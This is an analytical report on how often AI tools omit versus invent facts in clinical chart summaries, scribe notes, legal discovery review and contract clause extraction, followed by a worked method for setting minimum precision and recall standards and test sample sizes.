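Physicians' comments on AI chart summaries at UC San Diego give almost the same ratio of omissions to hallucinations, about nine to one, but they were collected much less systematically. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool built into the Epic record system before its deployment. Nobody audited the 147 summaries. The 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations come from comments that 10 physicians chose to write, so they include only errors that a physician noticed and thought worth mentioning. At least one of the five hallucinations was a misreading, in which a heart valve's narrowing was "severe" in the note but "moderate" in the summary.

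Another 27 comments concerned the tool's limit of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, for the notes and summary combined. One physician complained that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. The tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and current models accept far more text, so this is probably less of a problem now. Longer inputs would not necessarily fix the other omissions, because many involved facts in notes the tool had received. One summary, for example, left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant.

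Omissions and hallucinations are much closer in frequency in emergency medicine. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise one clinician's note from each of 100 visits, and two emergency-medicine residents checked each summary against the note. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. Wrong statements counted as inaccuracies if the note contained the correct value and as hallucinations if it didn't, which is close to the distinction between misread and made-up facts.

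Those percentages count summaries with at least one error. The individual errors that Williams and colleagues list add up to 64 omissions and 58 wrong facts (48 hallucinations and 10 inaccuracies). Fifteen of the hallucinations were side effects of the study's design, because GPT-4 filled in identifying details that the hospital had blacked out in the notes. Another 24 were follow-up arrangements or advice about when to return, often sensible but absent from the note.

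The same study compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The share of summaries with inaccuracies fell from 36% to 10% and the share with hallucinations from 64% to 42%, but the share with omissions fell only from 50% to 47%. This fits the forecast by Roberts and colleagues that omissions will become the main problem as models improve, though a comparison of two old models is weak evidence of a trend. Results for a newer model are mixed. epocrates describes a study of MedAgentBrief, which drafts hospital summaries overnight with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Made-up content was rare (2%), but factual mistakes (20%) were nearly as common as missing information (25%). Some of the missing information was about events that happened after the tool wrote its draft.

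AI scribes show the opposite ratio. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the audit that found physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. A model searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

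Of the 618 findings, only 143 were omissions; 388 were wrong or added content, and the rest were misplaced text or fitted no category. The largest group concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

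Some of these errors might not occur in a hospital that gives its scribe the patient's record. The products didn't have the record, so they made up names, sexes and dates. Excluding these errors lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

A hospital study from August 2026 reports a far higher rate of wrong facts than Asgari and colleagues did. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the study, which examined 706 summaries that an Epic tool produced in a seven-hospital system. An automated detector split 671 of them into 40,452 small units and flagged 11.79% of the units as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. The choice of unit can't explain the gap with the 1.47% above, because larger units such as sentences should give a higher rate.

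Detector errors could explain some of the gap. In a check of only five summaries, the detector agreed with physicians on about 97% of units, but a 3% disagreement is large relative to a rate of 12%. The true rate could range from about 9%, if every disagreement were a false alarm, to about 15%, if every one were a miss.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. The tool could not report any fact that appeared only in the other 94%, but its recall wasn't necessarily 5.8%, because notes repeat one another and many are routine. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so the facts a doctor sees may depend on which version the tool produces. These figures don't include an omission rate, so they can't show whether omissions or hallucinations were more common.

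### Why the ratios differ

| Documents | How reviewers found errors | Missed | Wrong | Missed per wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 notes from consultation transcripts | Doctors checked every sentence | 1,712 | 191 | 9.0 |
| 147 chart summaries | Physicians commented freely | 46 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 100 emergency summaries | Residents checked ten topics | 64 | 58 | 1.1 |
| 565 AI scribe notes | Models searched, then tried to refute | 143 | 388 | 0.4 |

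The ratio depends a good deal on how a relevant fact is defined. In the study of consultation transcripts, 83% of the omissions were minor, and removing all minor errors cuts the ratio from 9.0 to 3.4. A reviewer with a stricter standard of importance would therefore report a much lower ratio for the same notes. People can reasonably disagree about which facts are important enough to count. The residents who checked the emergency summaries initially agreed a little less often on omissions than on hallucinations or inaccuracies, which Williams and colleagues attribute to doctors' differing preferences about what a summary should include.

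A summary of a longer source can leave out more. The emergency summaries condensed a single note of about 800 words to about 235, so GPT-4 received the whole source and could keep a large share of it. A chart summary may have to cover years of notes in a few paragraphs. An omission rate measured on emergency summaries is therefore likely to underestimate omissions in chart summaries.

It also matters whether the text is a summary or an original note. A summary is supposed to leave things out, whereas a scribe's note should contain everything important from the consultation. The scribe also has to work out what people said, and it can get facts wrong there too.

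Results from the three scribes suggest that using written transcripts instead of audio could substantially change the mix of errors. Scribe A received transcripts, while Scribes B and C received audio. About 65% of Scribe A's findings fell into groups that mainly concern omissions, such as dropped diagnoses, compared with about 20% for each of the others. Differences in product design could also explain this gap. In an earlier audit that Fox and colleagues cite, the same reviewers found that omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of another's.

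The number of errors reviewers count depends heavily on their instructions. Fox and colleagues had one model judge 1,295 possible errors twice, with the same evidence. The model upheld 9.3% when told to refute an error if it defensibly could, and 79.0% when asked what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A claim that a third of scribe notes contain an error is therefore hard to interpret without the reviewers' instructions.

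Two clinicians checked samples from the audit and endorsed 32 of 33 findings. They also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine. Their standard may therefore be closer to the lenient instruction, although clinicians may just tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

Fox and colleagues argue that differences like this could explain why the share of errors that are omissions varies across published scribe audits. It ranges from 54% to 86% in the human audits they compare and is 23% in their own. Their experiment only partly supports this explanation. Changing the instruction raised the omission share from 22% to 28%, and using the other company's model under the strict instruction raised it to 34%, both well below 54%.

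The method of searching for errors may matter more, but the experiment didn't test it. Ten of the eleven targeted searches looked for faults in what the note contained, and only one looked for omissions. The totals also count an error twice if two searches found it, so an invented examination had more chances to be counted than a missing allergy. The audit groups its 618 findings into about 265 distinct errors. Counting affected notes instead avoids the duplication. Omissions appeared in 15.4% of notes in the audit, close to the 18% in a pilot in which physicians assessed their own AI drafts.

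### From errors to patient harm

These studies rate the potential harm of errors, but their results differ on which kind is worse. An attending physician scored the errors in the emergency summaries from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The average was 0.67 for omissions, 0.42 for hallucinations and 0.70 for inaccuracies. Asgari and colleagues found the reverse order for omissions and hallucinations, although the gap between the two here is small enough that it could be due to chance. The low score for hallucinations makes sense because many were harmless advice about when to come back.

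Multiplying each average by the number of errors gives roughly 43 points for missed facts and 27 for wrong ones. This calculation assumes that a score of 6 is twice as bad as a score of 3, which the scale was not designed to guarantee. Averages can also hide the most serious errors. Only three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions of an emergency stroke alert and an eye-pressure reading. The third, which had the highest score of 6, was in a summary that gave a stroke as the likely cause of a patient's vertigo when the actual diagnosis was migraine. GPT-4 had made up the stroke diagnosis to fill a redacted passage, so the error might not have happened with the original note.

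The scribe audit graded 77% of its findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or threaten safety. That percentage doesn't apply to scribe errors in general, because the importance filter and the panel had already removed most of the less serious ones.

None of these ratings measures what happened to a patient. An error causes harm only if reviewers miss it, someone relies on it, and nothing else, such as the patient mentioning an allergy, corrects it in time. The scribe audit involved no real patients, and the San Diego physicians worked in a test version of the record system. The emergency summaries were of past visits and weren't used in anyone's care.

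Harm from an AI tool also has to be compared with harm from the alternative. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), another study led by Williams, 22 attending physicians compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. According to *Researchers*, a Healthcare Innovation news report that quotes the study's findings, the model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. Some of the physicians' apparent hallucinations may have been true, since a doctor can remember things that nobody wrote down. The reviewers had no overall preference.

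In some hospitals the alternative to a model-drafted summary is a late summary or none at all. Williams and colleagues cite research in which patients without a summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days. This is only an association, but it suggests that even a flawed draft could help patients if it gets a summary to the next doctor in time.

A trial large enough to measure rare harm would be expensive. If errors in clinician-written summaries seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000 and errors in AI drafts seriously harmed 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the studies above examined more than 706 documents.

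## Legal disclosure and contract review

American litigators were measuring recall in discovery long before language models were used to summarise patient records. In discovery, one side of a lawsuit (the producing party) searches its own files for documents that the other side (the requesting party) has asked for. Lawyers call documents that fit the request "responsive".

### Why recall became the main test

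In a 1985 experiment, experienced lawyers who searched by keyword believed they were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they were finding about 20%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues recount the experiment in *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (Journal of Technology Law & Policy, 2026).

In the 2010s lawyers began to use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from documents that people have labelled and predicts which of the others are responsive. Nobody has to read the documents with low scores. In 2012 Andrew Peck became the first federal judge to approve the method, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, relying partly on the planned quality checks and on studies comparing TAR with manual review. By 2015 Peck described it as settled law that TAR was acceptable. Newer tools give a language model a written description of what counts as responsive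 instead of labelled examples.

Ahmadia and colleagues call recall the measure most closely tied to the producing party's duty to make a reasonable search. Recall also deserves attention because the requesting party can judge precision by reading what it receives, but it can't look through the documents that the other side set aside.

Lawyers commonly accept recall of 70–75%. Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed threshold, because a patent case that depends on technical documents may justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute. They also warn against treating human review as the gold standard, citing a study in which human reviewers achieved about 55% recall and a generative AI system achieved 96%. Relativity, which sells review software, published that study, and one of Ahmadia's co-authors works there.

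### Why irrelevant documents still matter

Document review is the most expensive part of discovery. In a 2012 survey by the research institute RAND, it made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. Software with 95% recall and 10% precision selects nine irrelevant documents for every responsive one, and lawyers may have to check all ten before releasing any.

Reviewers check the selected documents for privilege, the rule that lets a client keep confidential legal advice from the other side. Suppose a system selects 10,000 documents, 2% of them privileged, and reviewers catch 95% of the privileged ones. They release 10 by mistake. If a less precise system selected 20,000 documents with the same share of privileged ones, they would release 20. A court may order the other side to return them, but the opposing lawyers will still know what they read.

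When a producing party screens for privilege, a missed document harms that party. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, reports that TAR has been less effective at finding privileged documents than responsive ones, so many lawyers still check for privilege one document at a time. That reason is technically sound, but the practice also fits the incentives of producing parties, who rely more on software to find responsive documents, where a miss would hurt their opponent.

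### A language model on a real case

In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested Relativity's aiR for Review on 1,600 documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The tool used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers work at Redgrave, a law firm that already used such tools for clients. They refined the instructions on two batches of 50 documents, then ran the tool on the full sample in about 35 minutes.

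Two lawyers who had led the original review made the answer key by dividing the 1,600 documents between them and judging each one again. They were told not to defer to the tool or the earlier coding, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding both. Neither lawyer judged the other's half, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed.

| The tool's prediction | Documents | Responsive, according to the lawyers |
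|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error, no prediction | 16 | 9 |

If only "relevant" predictions count, recall is 83.9% (469/559) and precision is 84.7% (469/554). An advance excerpt of the article gave recall as 89% and precision as 85%, but the final text in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy gives the lower recall figure.

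Of the 90 responsive documents that the tool missed, 69 were in the borderline pile. Producing that pile as well would add those 69 and 299 irrelevant documents, raising recall to 96.2% and lowering precision to 58.4%. This is worthwhile if missing a responsive document is more than about 4.3 times as bad as producing an irrelevant one. It would probably be better to have people read only the borderline pile. They would read about five documents for each responsive one, and if they judged every document in the pile correctly, recall would be 96.2% and precision 86.4%.

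The precision figure may not apply to other collections. In this sample, 35% of the documents were responsive. If only 5% of a collection were responsive and the tool made errors at the same rates, its precision would fall to about 35%.

The results also cover only emails and ordinary attachments. The researchers excluded about 6% of the documents for having no readable text, too little or too much. They had also set aside 200 of the company's workpapers, which are documents specific to its industry, but tagged only 50 by issue before concluding that the tool was ineffective at tagging them. The tool read the extracted text of one document at a time, so it couldn't use the separate cover page that explained each workpaper, follow links or tell whether someone had ticked a box.

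### Sorting documents by issue

Keeling and colleagues also had the tool tag the 1,600 documents with ten issues from the subpoena. They give detailed counts for three:

| Issue | Correct tags | Wrong tags | Missed tags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 76 | 0 | 18% | 100% |
| 3 | 64 | 36 | 8 | 64% | 89% |
| 8 | 50 | 0 | 11 | 100% | 82% |

(These percentages follow from the counts. The article reverses precision and recall for issue 3 and gives a recall of 75% for issue 8.)

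Issue 1 covered only documents from 2023, and the tool didn't have access to the dates stored with each file. Filtering by date first would probably have removed many of the wrong tags. On issue 5, where most of the relevant documents were spreadsheets and charts, the tool tagged only 13 of the 57 documents that the original reviewers had tagged.

The reported recall for issues is probably too high, because the lawyers re-examined only the documents on which the tool and the original reviewers disagreed. The original coding alone would also have been a poor answer key, because of the 380 disputed documents, the lawyers sided entirely with the tool on 167 and entirely with the original reviewers on 126.

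Keeling's *Results Are In* describes a later comparison of the same tool with conventional technology-assisted review on about 45,000 documents. According to an account in Conventus Law, the language model flagged more documents but with lower precision, which can be worthwhile because a single document can change a case.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

*Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a court considered the same tool. LinkedIn Premium subscribers accuse the company of monopolising a market. LinkedIn planned to run 25 keyword searches over the files of 19 people and use aiR to classify the results as responsive or not. Human reviewers would check only samples of its classifications.

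The subscribers asked the court to forbid the keyword step and make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files. They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied every request in an order signed on June 30, 2026.

Beeler had two independent reasons for refusing the statistics, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). First, the case already had an order on electronic documents, which required each side to disclose only whether it would use TAR. Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR, so LinkedIn had done enough by announcing it. Second, courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", or demands for information about how an opponent conducted its search. To get the statistics, the subscribers needed evidence of a specific deficiency. They pointed only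 to the number of documents under review, 204,444, which Beeler held was not enough.

Beeler refused to extend the search on grounds of proportionality, the principle that the burden of discovery should fit the needs of the case. Two of the 19 people had about 800 gigabytes of files between them, and the full set would have come to several terabytes. Beeler found that processing and storing so much material, and having people review it, would be a substantial burden. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, notes that AI has made discovery faster and sometimes cheaper, but not free. The subscribers had also never shown that the 25 searches were too narrow. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the searches within 21 days.

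DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions about responsiveness. But the ruling is weak evidence that judges consider the tool accurate, because the subscribers never challenged that use and the order does not bind other courts.

The keyword step may need closer checking than the language model. If the searches let through 80% of the responsive documents and aiR finds 84% of those, overall recall is 67%. An elusion sample drawn from aiR's rejects would not detect the 20% lost to the keyword searches. Even if the subscribers had obtained the statistics, the estimate could have been misleadingly good.

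### Who pays for a missed document

Only LinkedIn can measure elusion, because only LinkedIn has the rejected documents. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out this asymmetry. The subscribers must show a deficiency before they can see the figures that would best reveal one. They can look for gaps in what they receive, such as an email thread with no replies or a manager with suspiciously few messages. Such gaps might expose a lost mailbox, but they are unlikely to expose a review that missed a third of the responsive documents if the missed ones are scattered across everyone's files.

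In the harm formula, a missed document usually does the producing party little harm, so a party that considered only its own interests would prefer high precision and tolerate low recall. But its lawyers must certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, and a court can order the party to repeat a defective review. The threat of a repeat is much weaker if nobody outside the company can detect the defect.

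A reasonable argument for Beeler's rule is that without it, parties could demand statistics in every lawsuit, even when the search went well, and then argue about how to interpret them. This argument better supports refusing to order new tests than letting the producing party withhold results it already has, since handing over an existing estimate takes little effort.

Parties can avoid the problem by agreeing on disclosure early. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the LinkedIn order with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a case in the same court at about the same time, in which both sides agreed to share their prompts, validation results and elusion rates. Such an agreement is easier to reach when both sides have many documents to search. Consumers suing a company usually have few, so they have less to offer in exchange.

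### Whether recall and precision test interpretation

At a legal technology conference in March 2026, Peck played the judge in a mock hearing and accepted generative review based on its recall and precision. Cameron, in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objected that these statistics measure retrieval, not interpretation. They can show whether the right documents ended up in the set that a party hands over, but not whether the AI's summaries were faithful or its reasons for calling a document privileged were correct.

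Cameron is right about summaries and explanations, but the objection is weaker for decisions about responsiveness. Deciding whether an email fits a request takes interpretation, and comparing the tool's decisions with those of a lawyer tests the result. It doesn't test the tool's stated reasons. In the Keeling study, aiR generated a citation to text that wasn't in one document, and the software caught this and returned an error. But a false explanation attached to a correct decision would not affect recall or precision.

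Cameron's complaint about independent testing is stronger. Before courts accepted TAR, researchers compared competing systems in a public evaluation, the TREC Legal Track. Maura Grossman, whose research helped establish TAR, told Cameron's publication that lawyers had started using generative tools without such a comparison. The Keeling study doesn't provide an independent comparison, because it covers one tool on one matter and comes from a firm that was already using generative tools.

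### Contract clauses and the answer "none"

In contract review, the company that pays for the search is usually also the one harmed by what the search misses. For instance, a company that plans to buy another has its lawyers search the seller's contracts for liabilities that could lower the price or end the deal. The buyer can choose its own balance between reading irrelevant clauses and missing important ones.

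*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 commercial contracts from CUAD, a public dataset that law students labelled under lawyers' supervision. For each of 41 types of clause, a model had to quote the relevant text or answer "no related clause". For about 70% of the questions, the contract had no relevant clause.

The researchers measured what they call laziness, the rate at which a model answered "no related clause" when the contract contained one. The rate was 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B with reasoning off and 0% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's F1 was only 18.8%, although the researchers describe its laziness result as impressive.

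The main results list F1 and F2 without precision and recall, but the two scores together determine both. Rearranging the F-beta formula gives

$$\frac{FN}{TP} = \frac{1}{3}\left[5\left(\frac{1}{F_2}-1\right) - 2\left(\frac{1}{F_1}-1\right)\right] \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{1}{1+FN/TP}$$

and precision then follows from recall and F1. The last three columns below are estimates from this calculation, which assumes that the researchers pooled all the questions:

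| Model | False "no related clause" | F1 | Recall | Precision | Answered when there was no clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, compressed | 30.6% | 47.5% | 35% | 73% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 64.1% | 69% | 60% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 49.7% | 71% | 38% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 18.8% | 31% | 13% | 85% |

Gemma never wrongly answered "no related clause" because it rarely gave that answer. It produced text for about 85% of the questions that had no relevant clause. When there was a relevant clause, it failed to quote the whole clause more than two thirds of the time. Qwen wrongly answered "no related clause" far more often, yet it had slightly higher recall than Gemma and more than five times the precision.

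A model can miss a clause by wrongly answering "no related clause", quoting the wrong passage, or quoting only part of the right one. Turning on reasoning for the compressed Qwen model cut its false "no related clause" rate from 30.6% to 12.5%, but its F1 fell from 47.5% to 18.7%. A buyer who compared only the false "no related clause" rates would have thought that reasoning improved the model.

The benchmark also overstates precision. It counts a false positive only when the model returns text for a clause the contract doesn't contain. If the contract has the clause and the model quotes the wrong passage, the benchmark counts a missed clause but no false positive.

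Accuracy differs widely between types of clause, which average scores don't show. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of around 90% on simple items such as the governing law. Its score was close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. Missing these clauses can be expensive. The models all date from around mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

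### A high-recall setting on the same contracts

Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested a version of RoBERTa on the same 102 contracts. RoBERTa is much older and smaller than today's language models, and this version was trained to pick out contract clauses. Tekin set a separate confidence threshold for each type of clause, aiming for 90% recall on 62 other contracts. On the 102 contracts, the model found 2,172 of 2,643 labelled passages, a recall of 82.2%. Some of the 62 contracts may have been in the model's training data, which could explain part of the shortfall from 90%.

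Precision was 8.2%. The model returned 30,464 passages, or about 300 per contract and 14 for every labelled passage it found. It returned text for 45.4% of the questions that had no answer, and 64% of its output came from those questions. The 45.4% rate doesn't depend on how closely a quotation must match the answer key, so it is roughly comparable with the last column of the table. By this measure, the old model over-reported about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than twice as often as GPT-4.1.

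The 8.2% precision understates how much of the output a lawyer would find relevant. CUAD's formula counts a clause once even when several overlapping passages match it, but counts every unmatched passage separately. Of the passages returned, 20.3% matched something in the answer key, so a lawyer would find about one in five relevant.

The thresholds explain some of the excess. For 12 clause types, no threshold reached 90% recall, so Tekin used the lowest available. The model then returned text for all 70 contracts that had no minimum purchase commitment and all 95 that had no clause against disparaging the other party.

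The model had the opposite problem with source code escrow clauses, which require a company to deposit its program code with a third party. The 62 contracts contained no examples, so Tekin couldn't set a threshold. The model returned nothing, so it had no false positives but missed all five labelled passages.

All five came from a single contract, the only one of the 102 with such a clause. Only nine of the 41 types are present in at least 30 of the test contracts and absent from at least 30. A buyer mainly worried about a rare clause would learn little from CUAD about how often a system misses it, and would have to collect contracts that contain it.

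## Setting an acceptance standard for a particular use

An acceptance standard is a set of minimum scores a system must reach before an organisation uses it for a particular job. The organisation should write the standard before anyone tests the system, because people who already like a product can usually find a reason to excuse a weak result.

### From a decision to minimum scores

The standard starts with the decision that depends on the output. Suppose a hospital wants a system to extract facts from the records surgical patients bring from elsewhere. An anaesthetist will use the facts to choose drugs, so the standard has to cover drug allergies and the doses of current medicines. The booking office may also want appointment dates.

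Each fact type then gets its own minimum precision and recall. These percentages are easier to judge when converted into errors per year. If the 5,000 such records the hospital receives each year contain 1,000 allergies, a recall of 95% means 50 missed allergies and a recall of 99% means 10. Whether 10 is acceptable depends on how many the staff miss now and on what other checks would catch them, such as the anaesthetist asking the patient. The cost ratio can then guide how much precision to give up for more recall.

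Testing can't rule out an error that the hospital would never accept, such as an invented do-not-resuscitate instruction. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 records, the hospital would need about 30,000 test records with no such errors. A more practical safeguard is to require a person to confirm any such instruction in the source before anyone acts on it.

### How the use changes the minimums

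The same system could be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another. The figures below are illustrations, with precision first and recall second:

| Fact type | Unattended database feed | Draft checked by an expert | First search that a person completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies | 98%, 99% | 90%, 99% | 20%, 99% |
| Drug doses | 99%, 97% | 98%, 97% | 30%, 97% |
| Appointment dates | 95%, 85% | 85%, 85% | 30%, 85% |

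In an unattended feed, nobody corrects the output before other software uses it, so the minimums for precision and completeness both have to be strict for any fact that matters.

An expert who checks a draft can make up for some lack of precision. If precision is 90% and the expert removes 80% of the wrong facts, about 98% of the remaining facts are right. But if recall is 90% and the expert finds and adds 10% of the missing facts, recall rises only to 91%. The precision required for doses is still high in the table because a misread dose looks plausible, and clinicians in the paediatric discharge trial corrected few of the plausible misreadings they saw.

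In a first search, low precision mainly adds reading time, so the minimums for precision can be much lower. High recall is essential if the person works only from the candidates, but a tool with poor recall can still provide a useful start if the person reads the rest of the record anyway.

Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025) used this kind of standard in the latest update of their review, *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*. They screened most of the search results with software that ranked the studies most likely to be relevant first, and stopped at an estimated recall of 95%.

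### How many facts to test

If a system's true recall is $R$, the chance that it finds all $n$ facts in a test is $R^n$. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the test needs enough facts that a system with lower recall would have no more than a 5% chance of finding them all:

$$0.95^{59} = 4.8\% \qquad 0.99^{299} = 4.95\%$$

A test with no misses therefore needs 59 true facts to support a minimum recall of 95%, and 299 to support 99%. The same numbers apply to precision, with reported facts in place of true ones.

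A perfect score is a harsh requirement. A system with a true recall of 99% would pass the 59-fact test only 55% of the time. Larger tests can allow a few misses:

| Misses allowed | Facts needed to show 95% recall | Facts needed to show 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

With 181 facts and up to four misses allowed, the system with 99% recall would pass about 96% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the row before testing. Extending the test to 93 facts whenever the first 59 include one miss raises the chance of accepting a system with 95% recall from about 5% to 7.5%. Testing many products has a similar effect. If ten products all have a true recall of 95%, the chance that at least one finds all 59 facts is roughly 40%.

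These sample sizes apply to each fact type separately. If one record in five contains an allergy, finding 59 allergies takes about 295 records, and finding 299 takes about 1,500. An organisation that can't review that many records should claim only what its evidence supports, or keep a person responsible for that fact type.

### Why facts from one document count for less

The calculation assumes that each fact is an independent test of the system, but facts in the same document often fail together, because a bad scan, a truncated input or a failed search can affect all of them. Suppose 59 facts come from only six records, and the facts in each record are either all found or all missed. The test then contains six independent results. Six successes out of six show only that recall is at least 61%.

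Real documents usually fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure how alike the results within a document are with a correlation $\rho$. They then divide the number of facts by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of facts per document, to get the equivalent number of independent facts. With ten facts per document and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the evaluator would need about 166 facts to match 59 independent ones.

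Testing one randomly chosen fact from each document avoids most of this problem. However, it gives long and short records equal weight, and long records tend to have more omissions. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting each result by the number of facts in its record, or by setting a separate minimum for long records. Documents from the same clinic may also share a template, so the sample should cover every place that will send documents to the system.

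### Weak fact types behind a good average

If allergies make up 5% of the facts, a system that finds only 60% of the allergies but every other fact has an overall recall of 98%. The missed allergies would not be apparent from that average alone.

Published results show similar differences between types of fact. In the sepsis study by Oami and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o extracted 81.6% of background items without error, but only 64.4% of outcome items. Pooling the two gives about 77%, which understates accuracy on background items and overstates it on outcomes. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* describes the system as promising for text fields with human input, but inadequate for numbers. The GPT-4o version was 72.6% accurate on the dataset used for development and 96.3% accurate on an external one, so a vendor's score on documents it chose is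 a poor substitute for a test on the buyer's own documents.

### Adding a source check

A developer can often meet the minimums for both precision and completeness more easily in two steps than in one. The first step extracts every fact that might be right, and the second checks each fact against the document and deletes those that lack support.

Suppose the documents contain 1,000 wanted facts. The first pass has 98% recall and 60% precision, and the check keeps 97% of the true facts and removes 90% of the wrong ones:

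| Stage | True facts | Wrong facts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pass | 980 | 653 | 60% | 98% |
| After the source check | 951 | 65 | 94% | 95% |

The check removes 588 wrong facts and 29 true ones, so it reduces total harm unless a missed fact is more than about 20 times as bad as a wrong one. Using the check is an easy choice for appointment dates, but it might not be for allergies. The hospital could keep rejected allergies on a separate list for a person to review, and about one in every 21 would be true.

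Even a perfect check would leave recall at 98%, because it examines only what the first pass reported, which leaves out the other 20 facts. A check that can correct values as well as delete them may recover the true dose from a misreading, but it can't recover a drug that the first pass never listed.

The evaluator has to measure the 97% and 90% figures on errors that this first pass makes. A check that removes obvious planted errors may accept subtler mistakes, particularly if the same model wrote them. The finished design's true recall is about 95.1%, barely above the 95% minimum, so it would pass the 59-fact test for that minimum only about 5% of the time.

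### When a system answers "not found"

Abstention can prevent wrong facts, but only if the system abstains on the right questions. *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* tested this on 33 papers with 11 questions each. Human reviewers found relevant information for 74% of the 363 combinations of paper and question. Elicit, a commercial research tool, gave an answer for all but one. It therefore almost never missed information, but it also answered nearly every question it should have left blank.

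A single run of GPT-4 Turbo abstained far more often than Elicit. In 15% of the combinations, it gave an answer where the reviewers found nothing, and in 21% it reported nothing where they found something. If the reviewers' judgements are treated as correct, about two thirds of its "not found" answers were wrong, and it detected the presence of information with about 78% precision and 72% recall, compared with about 74% and nearly 100% for Elicit. Abstaining more often raised precision by about 4 points but lowered recall by about 28. The model is old, but a buyer can run the same comparison on a current one.

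Models may also invent a value when the document doesn't give one. In their review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, Gong, Bang and Shin (2026) report that a model fabricated outcome values at a rate of 5.2% instead of marking them missing. The figure appears to come from *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, whose conclusion describes it more broadly as the error rate of the extracted data. Gong and colleagues also report that repeated runs gave the same answer 94.1% of the time in general, but only 77.2% of the time when the source paper didn't state the information. An answer that changes between runs may therefore be a sign that the document doesn't contain the information.

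The output should distinguish between a record that documents no allergies and one in which the system found no allergy information. If a database stores both as an empty field, prescribing software may treat missing information as confirmation that the patient can take penicillin.

### When two models agree

Requiring two models to agree is another way to raise precision. Gong and colleagues report that it cut hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25%, though the lower rate applies only to answers on which the models agreed. In the primary study, *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted 23 items from publications about prostate cancer trials.

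On the 17 test publications, they agreed on 342 of 391 answers and disagreed on 49. The researchers then showed each model the other's answer to the disputed questions and asked it to reconsider:

| Answers | Number | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed from the start | 342 | 94% | 0.25% |
| Agreed after reconsidering | 25 | 76% | 8.3% |
| Still disagreed, GPT-4 Turbo's answer | 24 | 18% | 56% |
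| Still disagreed, Claude's answer | 24 | 45% | 48% |

Checking whether the models agreed mostly sorted the hallucinations into the disputed answers rather than removing them. Before the models reconsidered, 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's disputed answers and 41% of Claude's were hallucinations. An organisation that discarded all 49 disputed answers would keep about 321 correct answers, or 82% of the full set, whereas either model alone got about 90% right.

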